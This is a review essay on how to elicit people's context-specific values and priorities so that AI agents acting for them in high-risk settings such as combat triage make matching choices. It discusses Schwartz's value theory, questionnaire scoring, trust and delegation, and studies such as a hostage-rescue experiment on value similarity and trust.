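# Eliciting Context-Dependent Values for AI Agents in High-Risk Settings

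## Values, traits and decisions in high-risk settings

Value elicitation means finding out what a person treats as important through questions, interviews or observed choices. It matters to designers of AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions with little supervision) because an agent that acts in someone's place has to judge what matters most as well as what is true. In triage, rescue and other dangerous work, those priorities can determine who lives. Psychologists already have well-tested questionnaires on general values and personality, and most people can fill one in within minutes, but it is unclear whether the answers give an agent enough information to act on. The alternative is to ask about people's choices, or observe them, in the situation itself.

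A medic reaches two casualties and has time to treat only one. Casualty A is bleeding badly, with a 30% chance of living if treated and no chance otherwise. Casualty B has a 90% chance with treatment and a 50% chance without. Treating A yields 0.8 expected survivors (0.3 + 0.5) and treating B yields 0.9. The medic would treat B if she wants as many people as possible to survive, but A if she believes the person in the greatest danger comes first. What would an AI agent have to know about her to make the same choice?

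The figures in this example are invented, but researchers use similar choices. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) gave participants short triage problems with two casualties and a fixed set of actions to measure how strongly each person favours saving the most lives. They also tested for a second priority, a survivor's expected quality of life. In our example, some medics who had chosen B would hesitate if B would live but never walk again.

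Values are only part of what the agent would need. *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), a news release from the US defence research agency DARPA, quotes programme manager Matt Turek on what an algorithm might have to share with a trusted human: how it evaluates a situation, uses domain knowledge and responds to time pressure, and which principles or values it uses to prioritise care.

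### Values, traits, preferences and norms

A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important and uses to judge actions. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz writes that values hold across situations and that each person ranks them. If the medic values the welfare of all people, that value would guide her when she votes or argues with a neighbour, as well as when she treats a casualty.

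A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks particular options in a given situation, such as treating patient A before patient B. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, such as a triage protocol that sends medics to the most urgent treatable case. A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. A conscientious medic will probably check a tourniquet twice, whether she is treating A or B.

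These differences matter because the same choice can have several possible causes. Suppose she treats A. She may want to protect whoever is worst off, the protocol may rank A first, or she may tend to act on the first casualty she sees. An agent that has recorded only her choice cannot tell which explanation is right, so it won't know what she would do if the protocol changed or B were nearer.

Military researchers often use a looser term, the decision-maker attribute, which cuts across these categories. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes it as a factor, other than competence and expertise, that shapes how an expert makes a difficult decision. Its examples are values, how much information an expert needs before deciding, and how the expert handles uncertainty. DARPA says there is no canonical set of attributes. *ALIGN*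 (2025), a study of language models in triage, used six, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", which is more specific than anything on a general list of human values. In one scenario, a model set to high moral desert had to choose between treating a thief and treating the person who had tried to stop the thief, and it treated the latter.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz's own list is the best known. He derived ten basic values from three requirements that every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of the group. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so security, at the bottom, is also next to power.

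| Value | Central goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
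| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |

The order of the values reflects the motivations behind them. Neighbours on the circle are compatible because one action can often serve both. A person who seeks success, for example, usually gains status too. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when seeking personal success gets in the way of helping others or seeking novelty undermines custom. Two axes summarise these conflicts: self-enhancement versus self-transcendence, and openness to change versus conservation. Schwartz reports support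 for this structure in samples from 67 countries. People differ in how much importance they give each value, but the pattern of conflict stays much the same.

For the medic, the most interesting pair may be two neighbouring values: benevolence, which covers the people she deals with often, and universalism, which covers everyone. If A belongs to her unit and B is a stranger, the two values can point to different casualties, although both sit at the self-transcendence end of the axis. A profile that described her only as caring about others would not capture this conflict.

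### Scoring the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz measures the ten values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, for instance someone to whom being rich is important. Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The questionnaire never uses the word "value". *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) sets out a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, with three items for universalism and two for each of the other values.

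The first step in scoring is to average the answers to the items for each value, coded from 1 to 6, with 6 for "very much like me". If the medic answers 5 to both security items, her raw security score is 5. Documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute, shows that the survey's raw data files use the opposite order, with 1 for "very much like me", so anyone using them has to reverse the codes first.

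A raw 5 is hard to interpret alone, because some people say nearly every portrait is like them and others say hardly any are. Researchers therefore often centre the scores by subtracting the person's own mean over all the items. If the medic's mean is 4.2, her centred score on security is 5 − 4.2 = +0.8, which is above her average. A raw 2.5 on power would become −1.7. A colleague with the same raw 5 on security but a mean of 5.3 gets −0.3, so security is one of his less important values. Schwartz argues for centring because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so the scores should reflect their relative importance.

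Centring also discards information about how highly a person rates values overall. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person who gives every value a low rating may care less about values as guides to life. After centring, that person can look identical to someone who holds all ten with conviction. For an agent choosing between two casualties, the ranking of values probably matters more than their overall level, but how firmly the medic holds to that ranking might still matter when an order or a protocol conflicts with it.

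The scores are fairly stable, partly because the questionnaire leaves situations out. When students filled it in twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany, the two rounds correlated at .62 to .88. Schwartz objects to survey items tied to current conditions because the answers change with those conditions. In one older scale, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changed how many people counted as materialists. That is a good reason to keep context out of a measure of general values, but it also means the medic's +0.8 doesn't show whose security she would protect or what she would give up to do so. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) accepts that priorities in a situation may vary around the general ones, and notes that researchers can reword the instructions to measure context-specific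 values, which apply in one setting such as work.

### The Big Five

Researchers usually measure general personality with the Big Five, a model that describes people by five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings). Each trait is a scale, and people are normally scored on it from questionnaires in which they rate how they behave and feel. Traits and values overlap; agreeable people, for example, tend to rank benevolence high and power low. But a trait score describes how the medic usually behaves, and two equally agreeable medics can still disagree about whether to go to A or B.

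### What makes a setting high-risk

A high-risk setting is one where decisions can cost lives or do grave harm, usually under time pressure and uncertainty. Most definitions centre on how serious a mistake would be. A survey in *Position* (2026) about AI that allocates kidneys used "high stakes" for decisions where a mistake will "dramatically affect people's lives or wellbeing". Many such decisions still have a correct answer. For example, the wrong dose of a common drug can kill, but competent doctors agree on the right dose, and an agent can choose it without knowing any doctor's values.

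The medic's case is harder. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals behind the agency's research on AI for combat triage, counts a domain as difficult when the people trusted to decide there would choose differently and none of their choices is the single correct one. It attributes the difficulty to unclear facts, a shortage of time and supplies, and clashes between values. Its other examples are first response and disaster relief, and DARPA had added cyber defence by 2025. The call separates uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about how to value foreseeable outcomes. Better data reduces the first kind. In the example of A and B, the odds are exact, but two good medics could still disagree.

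When a decision has no right answer, an error rate cannot show whether an agent is fit for use. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) adapts a test from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends on a scan, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA proposed giving the same scenarios to trusted humans and to the algorithm, then checking whether the algorithm's decisions fall within the range of theirs. This works for comparing an agent with a group, but an agent meant to stand in for one particular medic has to decide much as she would, and another expert's defensible choice may be the wrong one.

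### Trust, reliance, acceptance and delegation

The medic accepts such an agent if she agrees to have it and use it. She relies on it if she acts on its output, for example by treating B on its advice without examining both casualties herself. She delegates to it if she lets it decide in her place. Trust is an attitude that can lead her to do any of these. DARPA uses the definition from the management scholar Roger Mayer and colleagues, who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. In their model, a person takes the risk when her trust outweighs the risk she perceives.

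People often accept an agent, rely on it, trust it or delegate to it without doing all four. A medic may accept an agent because her commander ordered it, or rely on it because she is exhausted. She may trust it a good deal but still make the decision herself because she will be held responsible for a death. She may also delegate to an agent she hardly trusts when she has forty casualties and no colleague within reach.

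*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) deliberately defines trust as the willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This ties trust to something a person might do, but it makes it harder to notice when someone trusts an algorithm without being willing to delegate to it, or is willing to delegate without trusting it. Cohn and colleagues, whose trial results varied with the priority and how it was measured, collected separate ratings for trust and willingness to delegate. Both ratings came from answers to questions, and a medic who says they would hand over a decision may not do so when treating a real casualty.

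### How to read a correlation

Much of the evidence on values, traits and trust is reported as a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities vary together across a group of people. Each person's two scores are converted to the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and r is the average product of these two numbers across the group. It ranges from −1 to +1. Zero means no straight-line relation, and a negative r means that people high on one measure tend to be low on the other.

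The square of the correlation r is the share of the variance between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An r of .2 means the prediction accounts for 4% of the variance, and the remaining 96% comes from other causes and measurement error. With an r of .5, it accounts for 25%.

In Schwartz's data from 3,210 South Africans, stimulation values correlated .37 with a scale of change seeking, accounting for about 14% of the variance, while hedonism values correlated .12 with alcohol use, accounting for 1.4%. Both correlations are statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a weak correlation can be. Schwartz concludes that other factors are critical in how much people drink.

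The scoring method can also affect these figures. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which power values correlated −.57 with agreeableness in studies that centred the ratings and −.25 in studies that did not. These correlations correspond to 32% and 6% of shared variance. The studies also differed in other ways, so centring may not explain the whole gap, but correlations based on different kinds of score may not be directly comparable.

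Small correlations are useful for predicting averages over thousands of people, but less useful to an agent that serves one medic. If a value correlates .2 with a behaviour and both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people who score above the median on the value will also be above the median on the behaviour, compared with 50 by chance. At a correlation of .5, the number is about 67. These correlations compare different people, so even a strong one does not show whether the same medic would choose the same casualty in a quiet clinic and under fire.

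## What makes a value matter in a particular situation

Even an agent with an accurate profile of the medic's general values would have to guess which of them she would use to choose between casualties A and B.

### Context-specific and salient values

*Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah, 2022) defines context-specific values as values "applicable and defined within a context". Privacy, for example, applies when someone decides what to share on social media, whereas physical health mostly does not. The meaning of privacy also depends on the setting. On social media it usually means control over who collects and passes on information about you, while on a hospital ward it may mean having a curtain round the bed.

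A context-specific value is tied to a setting, while a salient value is one that a person treats as relevant in the situation at hand, whatever its rank in her general profile. Preserving supplies for later casualties could be a context-specific value in triage, and most medics would probably recognise it. It becomes salient for our medic when she is down to her last two units of blood and lets the need to preserve them affect whom she treats. General values can be salient too. If she ranks security seventh out of ten but takes cover before she treats anyone, security is salient to her at that point.

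Conflict often makes a value salient. Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, quotes Schwartz's view that values may play little part in behaviour except when they conflict, and that people become aware of them mainly then. A medic with one casualty and plenty of time need not decide whether she cares more about saving the most lives or helping the worst off, because the same act serves both. She does have to decide when she must choose between A and B. Heath adds that a person may not feel a conflict that is present in the situation. For example, a medic who is certain that saving the most lives comes first may find it easy to choose B.

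Liscio and colleagues give three reasons why a general list of values such as Schwartz's is not enough for designing an agent. First, some values are irrelevant in some settings. Second, people express the same value differently in different settings. Fairness in triage might mean treating whoever needs it most, while fairness in pay might mean rewarding whoever did most of the work, so an agent that had learnt about fairness from pay disputes could misunderstand what a medic means by it. Third, a person can rank general values differently depending on the setting.

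Liscio and colleagues illustrate the problem with energy policy. A council could ask residents to choose between security and self-direction, or between landscape preservation and energy independence. The researchers expect residents to find the second choice easier to justify, and policymakers to learn more from it. Axies, their method for finding values specific to a situation, has people search a collection of public comments with the help of language software.

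The paper cites *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and Bacher, 2019) for the claim that the order of values can change. In that study, 52 sociology students in Austria and 61 in South Africa filled in the standard questionnaire, then a version that asked them to think of family and home. Two weeks later they answered again with university in mind. The students seemed to hold the same set of values throughout, but the context "somewhat influenced" how they ranked those values.

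That effect is modest, and some of it may be ordinary drift, since people's answers change over two weeks even when the context stays the same. Home and university are also both fairly safe places, so this study cannot show whether danger would change people's priorities more.

Liscio (2024), in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, separates two tasks for an agent's designers, identifying which values are relevant to a decision and estimating how a given person ranks them. Designers can succeed at one and fail at the other. An agent might identify the values relevant to triage but misjudge how the medic ranks them, or correctly estimate how she generally ranks values that triage does not involve.

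### The hostage-rescue experiment

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested whether people trust an agent more when its values resemble their own. They built agents directly from people's general profiles and put the agents in a dangerous scenario. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists, of whom 89, aged 22 to 32, passed an attention check.

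Each participant filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers ranked the ten values from that person's answers, and the participant chose between any values that tied. The researchers then divided the ranking into five pairs, one for each agent. Agent G1 promoted the top two values, G2 the next two, and so on down to G5. In the paper's worked example, G1 promoted security and self-direction, G2 tradition and conformity, G3 universalism and power, G4 benevolence and hedonism, and G5 achievement and stimulation.

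Participants then read about a hostage in a building in a marketplace and had to decide what to do before going in. The agents could check the building with sensors, infrared cameras and metal detectors, and warn of danger. The five agents appeared one at a time in a chat window, in random order. All of them reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear and an armour shield, and each added advice that reflected its two values. An agent promoting security and self-direction told the participant to follow social orders and protocols, and to hand the kidnapper to the police in keeping with national security law. It added that the participant was free to decide what equipment to take and how to deal with the situation.

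After each agent, participants answered three questions about similarity and five about trust on five-point scales. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) gives the wording. For similarity, participants rated whether the agent thought like them, shared their values, and acted as they would in the scenario. For trust, the ratings included whether they could rely on the agent and whether interacting with it was risky.

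Participants rated both G2 and G3 as more similar to themselves than G1, although G1 would have had the highest similarity ratings and G5 the lowest if the general profiles had carried over to the rescue. The researchers concluded that their attempt to control similarity had failed, and they ignored the five categories in the rest of the analysis.

They then compared how similar each agent seemed with how much the participant trusted it, whichever values it promoted. The two were clearly related, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.46. Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 73% of pairs of ratings, the agent with the higher similarity rating also had the higher trust rating. In a regression, perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variance in trust (r² = 0.308), and the predictions were typically off by about one point on the five-point scale.

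Participants also chose one agent to take into the building. More than 72% chose the one they had rated highest on similarity and trust, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Fifty-five explained their choice, and the researchers classed 42% of these explanations as about shared values and 23% as about balanced advice.

These results concern perceived similarity, which the researchers did not manage to control. Participants may have rated an agent as both similar and trustworthy because they thought its advice was sensible. Mehrotra and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the correlation could come from people judging the suggestions and the scenario consistently. Each participant also rated several agents, and a generous rater will score most agents highly on both scales. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether matching an agent to a person's questionnaire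 answers would increase trust. In this scenario, the agent built on participants' top two values was not the one that seemed most like them.

### Why the top values did not make an agent seem similar

One possible explanation is that the participants' top values had little to do with rescuing a hostage. Among people who rated G2 as more similar than G1, Mehrotra and colleagues found that G1 had most often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while G2 had most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. The researchers suggest that self-direction and universalism were real priorities for these people but not very relevant to a rescue, whereas security relates to safety and stimulation relates to the motivation to save the hostage. If so, the questionnaire measured the participants' values correctly, but the scenario made other values matter more.

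Mehrotra and colleagues proposed this explanation after the fact, and they use the word "speculate" themselves. Mehrotra's dissertation repeats it three years later in nearly the same words, without a new test. The explanation could also fit almost any result. Saving a stranger from a kidnapper looks like a good example of universalism, so a high score for the agents that promoted universalism would have been just as easy to explain.

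Another weakness of the value count is that it covers only the participants for whom G2 beat G1. If self-direction is a common top value among young people at universities, it would appear often in G1 whether or not it caused the failure. To support the salience explanation, the researchers would need to show that participants who rated G1 higher had top values better suited to a rescue.

The advice may also have conveyed values that the researchers did not intend. Three researchers needed three rounds of revision to agree on the wording, which they take as a sign of how easily people disagree about the value behind a sentence. In their sample text, telling someone to follow social orders and protocols was meant to express security, but in Schwartz's terms it sounds at least as much like conformity. Recommending an armour shield and then leaving the choice of equipment to the participant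 may come across as indecisive rather than respectful of independence. A participant who ranked self-direction first could therefore dislike that agent even while judging it by self-direction.

Mehrotra and colleagues briefly mention that people's value preferences may be inconsistent. Their design was sensitive to this because G1 and G2 promoted values next to each other in the ranking. In the worked example, three values tied for third place, and the participant's choice between them decided which went to G2. Slightly different answers on another day could have moved a value from one agent to another. Such inconsistency would blur the differences between agents near the top, but it doesn't easily explain why G2 and G3 both came out ahead of G1, since random changes should favour neither side.

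The wording of the advice is probably the strongest alternative to the salience explanation, since it could produce the same reversal. Nearly everyone would favor advice that sounds sensible in a rescue, whatever their values.

A new experiment could separate these explanations. Beforehand, one group would rate how much each of the ten values matters in a hostage rescue and in a calmer task, such as planning a library's budget. Another group would read each piece of advice and name the value behind it, and the researchers would rewrite any advice whose value readers misidentified. The main participants would take the general questionnaire twice and also say which values matter to them in each task. They would then meet agents that promote values from the top and bottom of their profile, some relevant to the task and some not. The researchers would record their predictions in advance.

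If salience explains the original result, the same participant should see a security-minded agent as more similar to themselves in the rescue than in the library, mainly among people who say security matters to them in a rescue. If people just prefer sensible advice, the agent should do equally well with those who say it doesn't. If unstable preferences explain the result, the failures should occur mostly among participants who answer the two questionnaires inconsistently.

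*Are we on the same page?* took one of these steps in a study of public trust in three institutions in the Dutch energy sector. The researchers measured people's own values and the values they saw in each institution separately, then tested whether a match between them went with higher ratings of similarity and trust. People saw more similarity, and trusted the institution more, when they strongly endorsed biospheric values, which concern protecting nature, and believed the institution did too. The study did not compare energy with other sectors, though it makes sense that nature would matter when people judge an energy institution. In the hostage experiment, the same method would have shown which values participants saw in G1.

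### Three accounts of how a situation affects values

Even if salience explains the hostage result, it does not explain what happens to a person's values when the situation changes. There are three main accounts of this, and an agent would need to learn something different about the medic under each.

A medic may have one fixed ranking of values, only some of which apply in a given situation. This is closest to Schwartz's view, summarised in *Value System Stability in the Mass Public* (Ciuk, 2011), that the relative importance of the relevant values guides action. Self-direction could rank first overall and still be irrelevant in triage. But if the medic ranks universalism above benevolence, universalism should take priority whenever both apply. An agent would need her general ranking and a list of the values that apply in triage, and the same list could be used for every medic.

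Alternatively, a person's priority may stay fixed while the actions that express it vary, which Cohn and colleagues call invariance. They describe a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible. She first treats the casualties with the best odds, then turns to more critical ones once she has saved enough people. Cohn and colleagues treat this as the same priority in new circumstances. This is one reason they represent each person by a distribution of choices over many situations instead of a single score. An agent would have to learn the medic's rule, including the point at which she switches.

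Cohn and colleagues adopted the principle of invariance to build their models. Their trials tested whether similar priorities lead to trust, not whether invariance holds. The principle is hard to disprove as it stands because, unless the researchers decide beforehand how many lives are "enough", they can describe any switch as a new expression of the old priority.

A third possibility is that the ranking itself changes. Heath traces this view to the psychologists Seligman and Katz, who argued in 1996 that people construct their ranking to fit the issue. They gave the example of someone who opposes capital punishment but supports abortion. This person puts the sanctity of life above the state's freedom to take a life, but below a woman's freedom to choose. Liscio similarly writes that value preferences can depend on the situation, the location and the people one is talking to. Someone who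 usually puts freedom before safety might reverse them in a pandemic. If this is right, an agent would have to learn the medic's ranking in triage itself, and perhaps learn it again when conditions there change.

A fixed ranking of values could also explain the abortion example. A person could always put a woman's freedom to choose first, the sanctity of life second and the state's freedom to kill last, with each issue bringing a different pair of these values into conflict. To show that a ranking has changed, researchers would need to see the same two values swap places.

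Choices between A and B could provide such a test. Suppose the medic treats B because she puts saving the most lives above helping the worst off. The researchers then change one thing at a time while keeping both casualties' odds the same.

| What changes | One ranking, partly applied | One priority, expressed differently | Ranking reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has already saved ten people that day | Still treats B | May switch to A, at the same number of lives in every setting | May switch to A, at a number that varies between settings |
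| She has just written a page about a badly wounded soldier whom medics passed over | Still treats B | Still treats B | May switch to A |

The writing task is useful because it changes nothing about the casualties. Seligman and Katz did something similar when they had people rank their values, write an essay about an issue, and then rank their values again. Other changes would be harder to interpret. If A belonged to the medic's unit, or if her commander was watching, she might switch because loyalty or obedience became relevant, which is consistent with a fixed ranking. A single switch would not be enough, since people are sometimes inconsistent for no reason, so the researchers would need to test many pairs of casualties and show that she switches more often after the writing task than without it.

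Existing studies only partly explain what makes a value matter in a particular situation. Heath surveyed 225 residents of Victoria, Canada, and then another 284. Participants rated their general values and read scenarios in which protecting the environment conflicted with economic gain, then rated how important each of the two was in that scenario. These importance ratings changed with the details of the scenario. How soon the environmental damage would occur had the largest effect, followed by the residents' self-interest and then social norms. Norms affected the ratings only when the decision was public rather than private.

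Most of these effects fit more than one account. Damage that comes sooner could raise the stakes without changing which value has priority, and a public decision could make other people's approval relevant. The limits Heath found on these effects are more informative. Residents' general ratings still guided their ratings in each scenario, and the more strongly they held a value, the less the details moved them. Residents who held neither value strongly were the easiest to sway, while those who clearly preferred one tended to stay with it. Those who held both strongly mostly followed their commitment to the environment, although Heath had expected them to feel torn and pay close attention to the details.

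Ciuk's experiment is closer to the writing task. In a 2010 survey of Americans, small changes in the information people received affected how important they considered values such as equality and economic security. The effect was larger when people rated each value separately than when they ranked values against each other, so someone who rates equality higher after reading about it may still rank it in the same place. When the ranking did change, two values seemed to swap places while the others kept their positions.

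Ciuk also compared surveys from 1994, 2003 and 2005. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed how the public ranked values, but not permanently. Ciuk suggests the attacks may only have made certain values come to mind more easily.

These findings suggest that people rank their values in a fairly stable order, but that circumstances can reverse the order of values ranked close together. That is a weaker claim than the one Seligman and Katz made, but it could matter a great deal in triage. A medic may find it hard to choose between A and B because she holds both priorities about equally, in which case she would be easy to sway. But none of these studies required people to choose between lives or to decide within seconds, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to triage.

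### The argument for eliciting values in the situation

The argument for learning an agent's priorities in the situation, rather than from a general questionnaire, depends on four premises. Each is given below as it applies to the medic, along with an objection.

1. An agent that acts for the medic in triage should use the priorities she would apply there. But people do not always stand by the priorities they have in danger. If fear leads her to treat her friends first, she may want an agent that follows what she thought when she was calm. It would be safer to say that the agent should use the priorities she endorses for triage. Researchers could then do some of the asking in advance, away from any casualties.

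2. Triage involves only some values, and they have a particular meaning there. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* gives a reason to doubt that people carry a separate set of values for each setting. Its authors find it puzzling that people who put little effort into politics could apply so many values to so many policy areas, and propose that two general values shape American opinion on the main issues. One or two broad values might do most of the work in medicine too.

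3. The medic's general profile does not show how she ranks the relevant values in triage. The hostage experiment offers only weak support for this, because poorly worded advice could have produced the same result. Heath's surveys suggest that it is false for some people, since residents with a clear general preference tended to keep it when the details changed. If the medic is like them, a short questionnaire might be enough for the conflicts it covers.

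4. Questions or choices set in triage would reveal her ranking at a reasonable cost. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 forced choices from each person for each scenario, which is a lot to ask of a working medic, and they made do with fewer. The questions might also influence the answers. A description that dwells on A's wounds could make her favour the worst off when she would not have done so in the field. Heath describes a related problem from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who argues that people dislike trading off core values and prefer to play down the one that loses. If the medic does this, her explanation of a choice will make her priorities sound firmer than they were. Researchers can check for some of these effects by changing the wording and order of the questions and seeing whether her choices stay the same.

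The premise about general profiles is the most open to dispute, but it can hold even if the medic ranks the ten values in Schwartz's questionnaire the same way in every situation. Saving the most lives and helping the worst off are both ways of caring about the welfare of all people, so the questionnaire counts both under universalism. A medic who scores high on universalism could therefore treat either casualty. Telling the two priorities apart would take extra questions, which would have to describe a choice much like the one between A and B.

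## Whether general profiles predict what people do under risk

Suppose casualty A belongs to the medic's unit, B is a stranger, and the medic scores much higher on benevolence than on universalism. This time her general profile favours A, but she may still treat B. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well values and traits predict behaviour, mostly in situations where little was at stake. There is less evidence from grave decisions, so predictions about the medic rely largely on findings about voting, donations and laboratory games, which may not fully apply in an emergency.

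### Values and everyday behaviour

Some values predict behaviour much better than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared people's values with common behaviours that express them. Across three studies, stimulation and tradition related strongly to the matching behaviours, while hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately. Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence related only marginally. This is a problem for anyone designing a rescue agent, because security and benevolence are two of the values a rescue seems most likely to involve.

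Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values predict behavior better than others. Most people help their friends because others expect it, so the helpers include many who rank benevolence low. Few people feel pressure to take up skydiving, so skydivers are mainly people who value excitement.

If this is right, a profile should predict behaviour least well where the rules are strictest. Two medics with opposite values will both follow a triage protocol that clearly puts A first. Their values can affect their choices more when the protocol doesn't cover the case or experts disagree about it. The weak result for benevolence in daily life may therefore understate its influence on the choice between A and B, though everyday behaviour cannot show whether it does.

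The strength of the relation also depends on how much a person cares about the value. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, used quantile correlations, which measure how closely two things are related at different points on a scale instead of giving one figure for everyone. People who considered a value highly important acted on it more often, and the relation between value and behaviour was also stronger among them. The pattern held even for behaviour limited by circumstances, such as the share of their spending that goes on clothes and shoes.

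Both measures in that research were self-reports, so people who like to think of themselves as generous could have exaggerated their values and their good deeds. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (2024) adds a time gap, so a passing mood is less likely to explain the result. In samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults, highly important values correlated significantly more strongly with behaviour one and two years later than less important values did. For tradition and universalism, the behaviours included donations to charity.

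An agent could therefore give more weight to the values that the medic rates very highly. Heath's surveys support this, since residents with strong commitments were the hardest to sway. But if she rates both benevolence and universalism very highly, her profile suggests that she will act on both, even though she can treat only one casualty.

Schwartz similarly argues that predicting an act requires knowing how much a person cares about the values it would harm as well as those it would promote. In one of his experiments, 90 people in Israel who had completed a values survey each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative choice was to keep the equivalent of €1 and give €0.80, which cost the giver €0.20 compared with the most selfish option. Cooperating correlated .38 with benevolence and −.37 with power, so each value accounted for about 14% of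 the variance.

Schwartz then split the participants at the median on both values. Of those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups. Together, the two opposed values predicted the choice much better than either one's correlation suggests. But the groups were small. If the most cooperative group had 23 members, 87% would be 20 people, and a few different decisions would have changed the figure noticeably.

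The game is encouraging for general profiles because participants made one real choice, with money at stake, and a questionnaire that didn't mention games predicted it fairly well. But Schwartz could work out beforehand which two values conflicted in that choice. That would be harder for A and B, where the medic might be weighing loyalty to her unit against fairness or the wish to save the most lives.

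Schwartz also describes a study of 2,849 adults around Rome who reported how they had voted in Italy's 2001 election. Voting for the centre-right coalition correlated −.28 with universalism and .20 with security. These correlations are modest, but income, occupation, education, gender, marital status and age each correlated less than .08 with the vote. Values explained almost three times as much of the variance in the vote as the Big Five traits. However, voters have weeks to think, and parties tell them which values are at stake.

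### Activating a value before a choice

None of these correlations shows that values cause behaviour. Schwartz bases the causal claim on experiments that activate a value, or bring it to mind, before people choose. In his account, a value affects behaviour only when something activates it, whether or not the person notices. For example, a car accident may activate security, and a job offer may activate achievement. Important values come to mind more easily, which would explain why they predict behaviour better.

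He relies most on the experiments in Verplanken and Holland's *Motivated decision-making* (2002). The researchers primed environmental values by exposing participants to related ideas before an apparently separate task. Participants then paid more attention to environmental information about products, gave it more weight and made greener choices, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. In another of the six studies, when the researchers made participants focus on themselves, those whose altruistic values were central to their self-image donated in line with those values.

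On this evidence, an agent would need to know both what the medic cares about and what in the situation brings it to mind. A medic who cares deeply about fairness might still overlook it if nothing about the two casualties made them think of it.

Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) reported in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that activating one value also suppresses its opposite. People primed with achievement solved more of a word puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, while people primed with benevolence did the reverse. Priming security made participants tidier and less curious. If the same effect occurred in triage, a radio message about keeping the unit safe could make a medic more protective of her own people and less willing to improvise.

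Later evidence makes that less likely. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* describes experiments with a large online sample and a sample of the general population. The researchers set their methods in advance and found no strong or consistent effect of priming on people's values, choices or intentions. Many other priming effects in social psychology have also failed to appear when researchers closely repeated the original experiments. In the two studies, however, people's values did correlate with their choices, as in earlier work.

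The correlation between values and behaviour is therefore better supported than the explanation that priming was supposed to provide. Values may still need to be activated in some broader sense, since a bleeding casualty is a far stronger prompt than a list of words. But it would be unwise to build an agent that revises its estimate of the medic's priorities based on what she has just read or heard.

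How soon someone has to act may matter more. In the experiments in *When values matter*, people's values predicted what they intended to do in the distant future, while practical considerations, such as feasibility, predicted what they intended to do soon. Values also matched intentions more closely when people thought about an act abstractly. A medic who fills in a questionnaire at her desk is thinking abstractly about a distant event, but once she reaches A and B, she may be thinking about practical considerations, such as which one she can lift.

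These were intentions rather than acts. Schwartz thinks values influence behaviour partly through planning, because people plan more thoroughly for goals that matter to them, but an emergency leaves little time for that. He thinks values also influence it through immediate feelings of attraction or aversion, which do not require conscious weighing. A medic might feel at once that she cannot leave a member of her unit, and her general values would then influence what she does even under fire.

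### Personal and situational values compared

Strack and Gennerich (2011), in *Personal and situational values predict ethical reasoning*, measured the influence of the person and the situation in the same experiment. They recruited 132 people in Germany, aged 16 to 77, who first chose between pairs of opposed values such as equality and authority. The participants then read seven short descriptions of a conflict between two values. Each description told them to imagine that they had already acted on one of these, for instance by keeping up a tradition. They rated ten possible justifications for what they had done, two for each of five ethical principles:

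- utilitarianism, which looks to the best outcome for everyone
- deontology, which looks to duty
- partiality, which looks to special ties such as family
- hedonism, which looks to one's own benefit
- intuitionism, which relies on a feeling that one simply has to act this way

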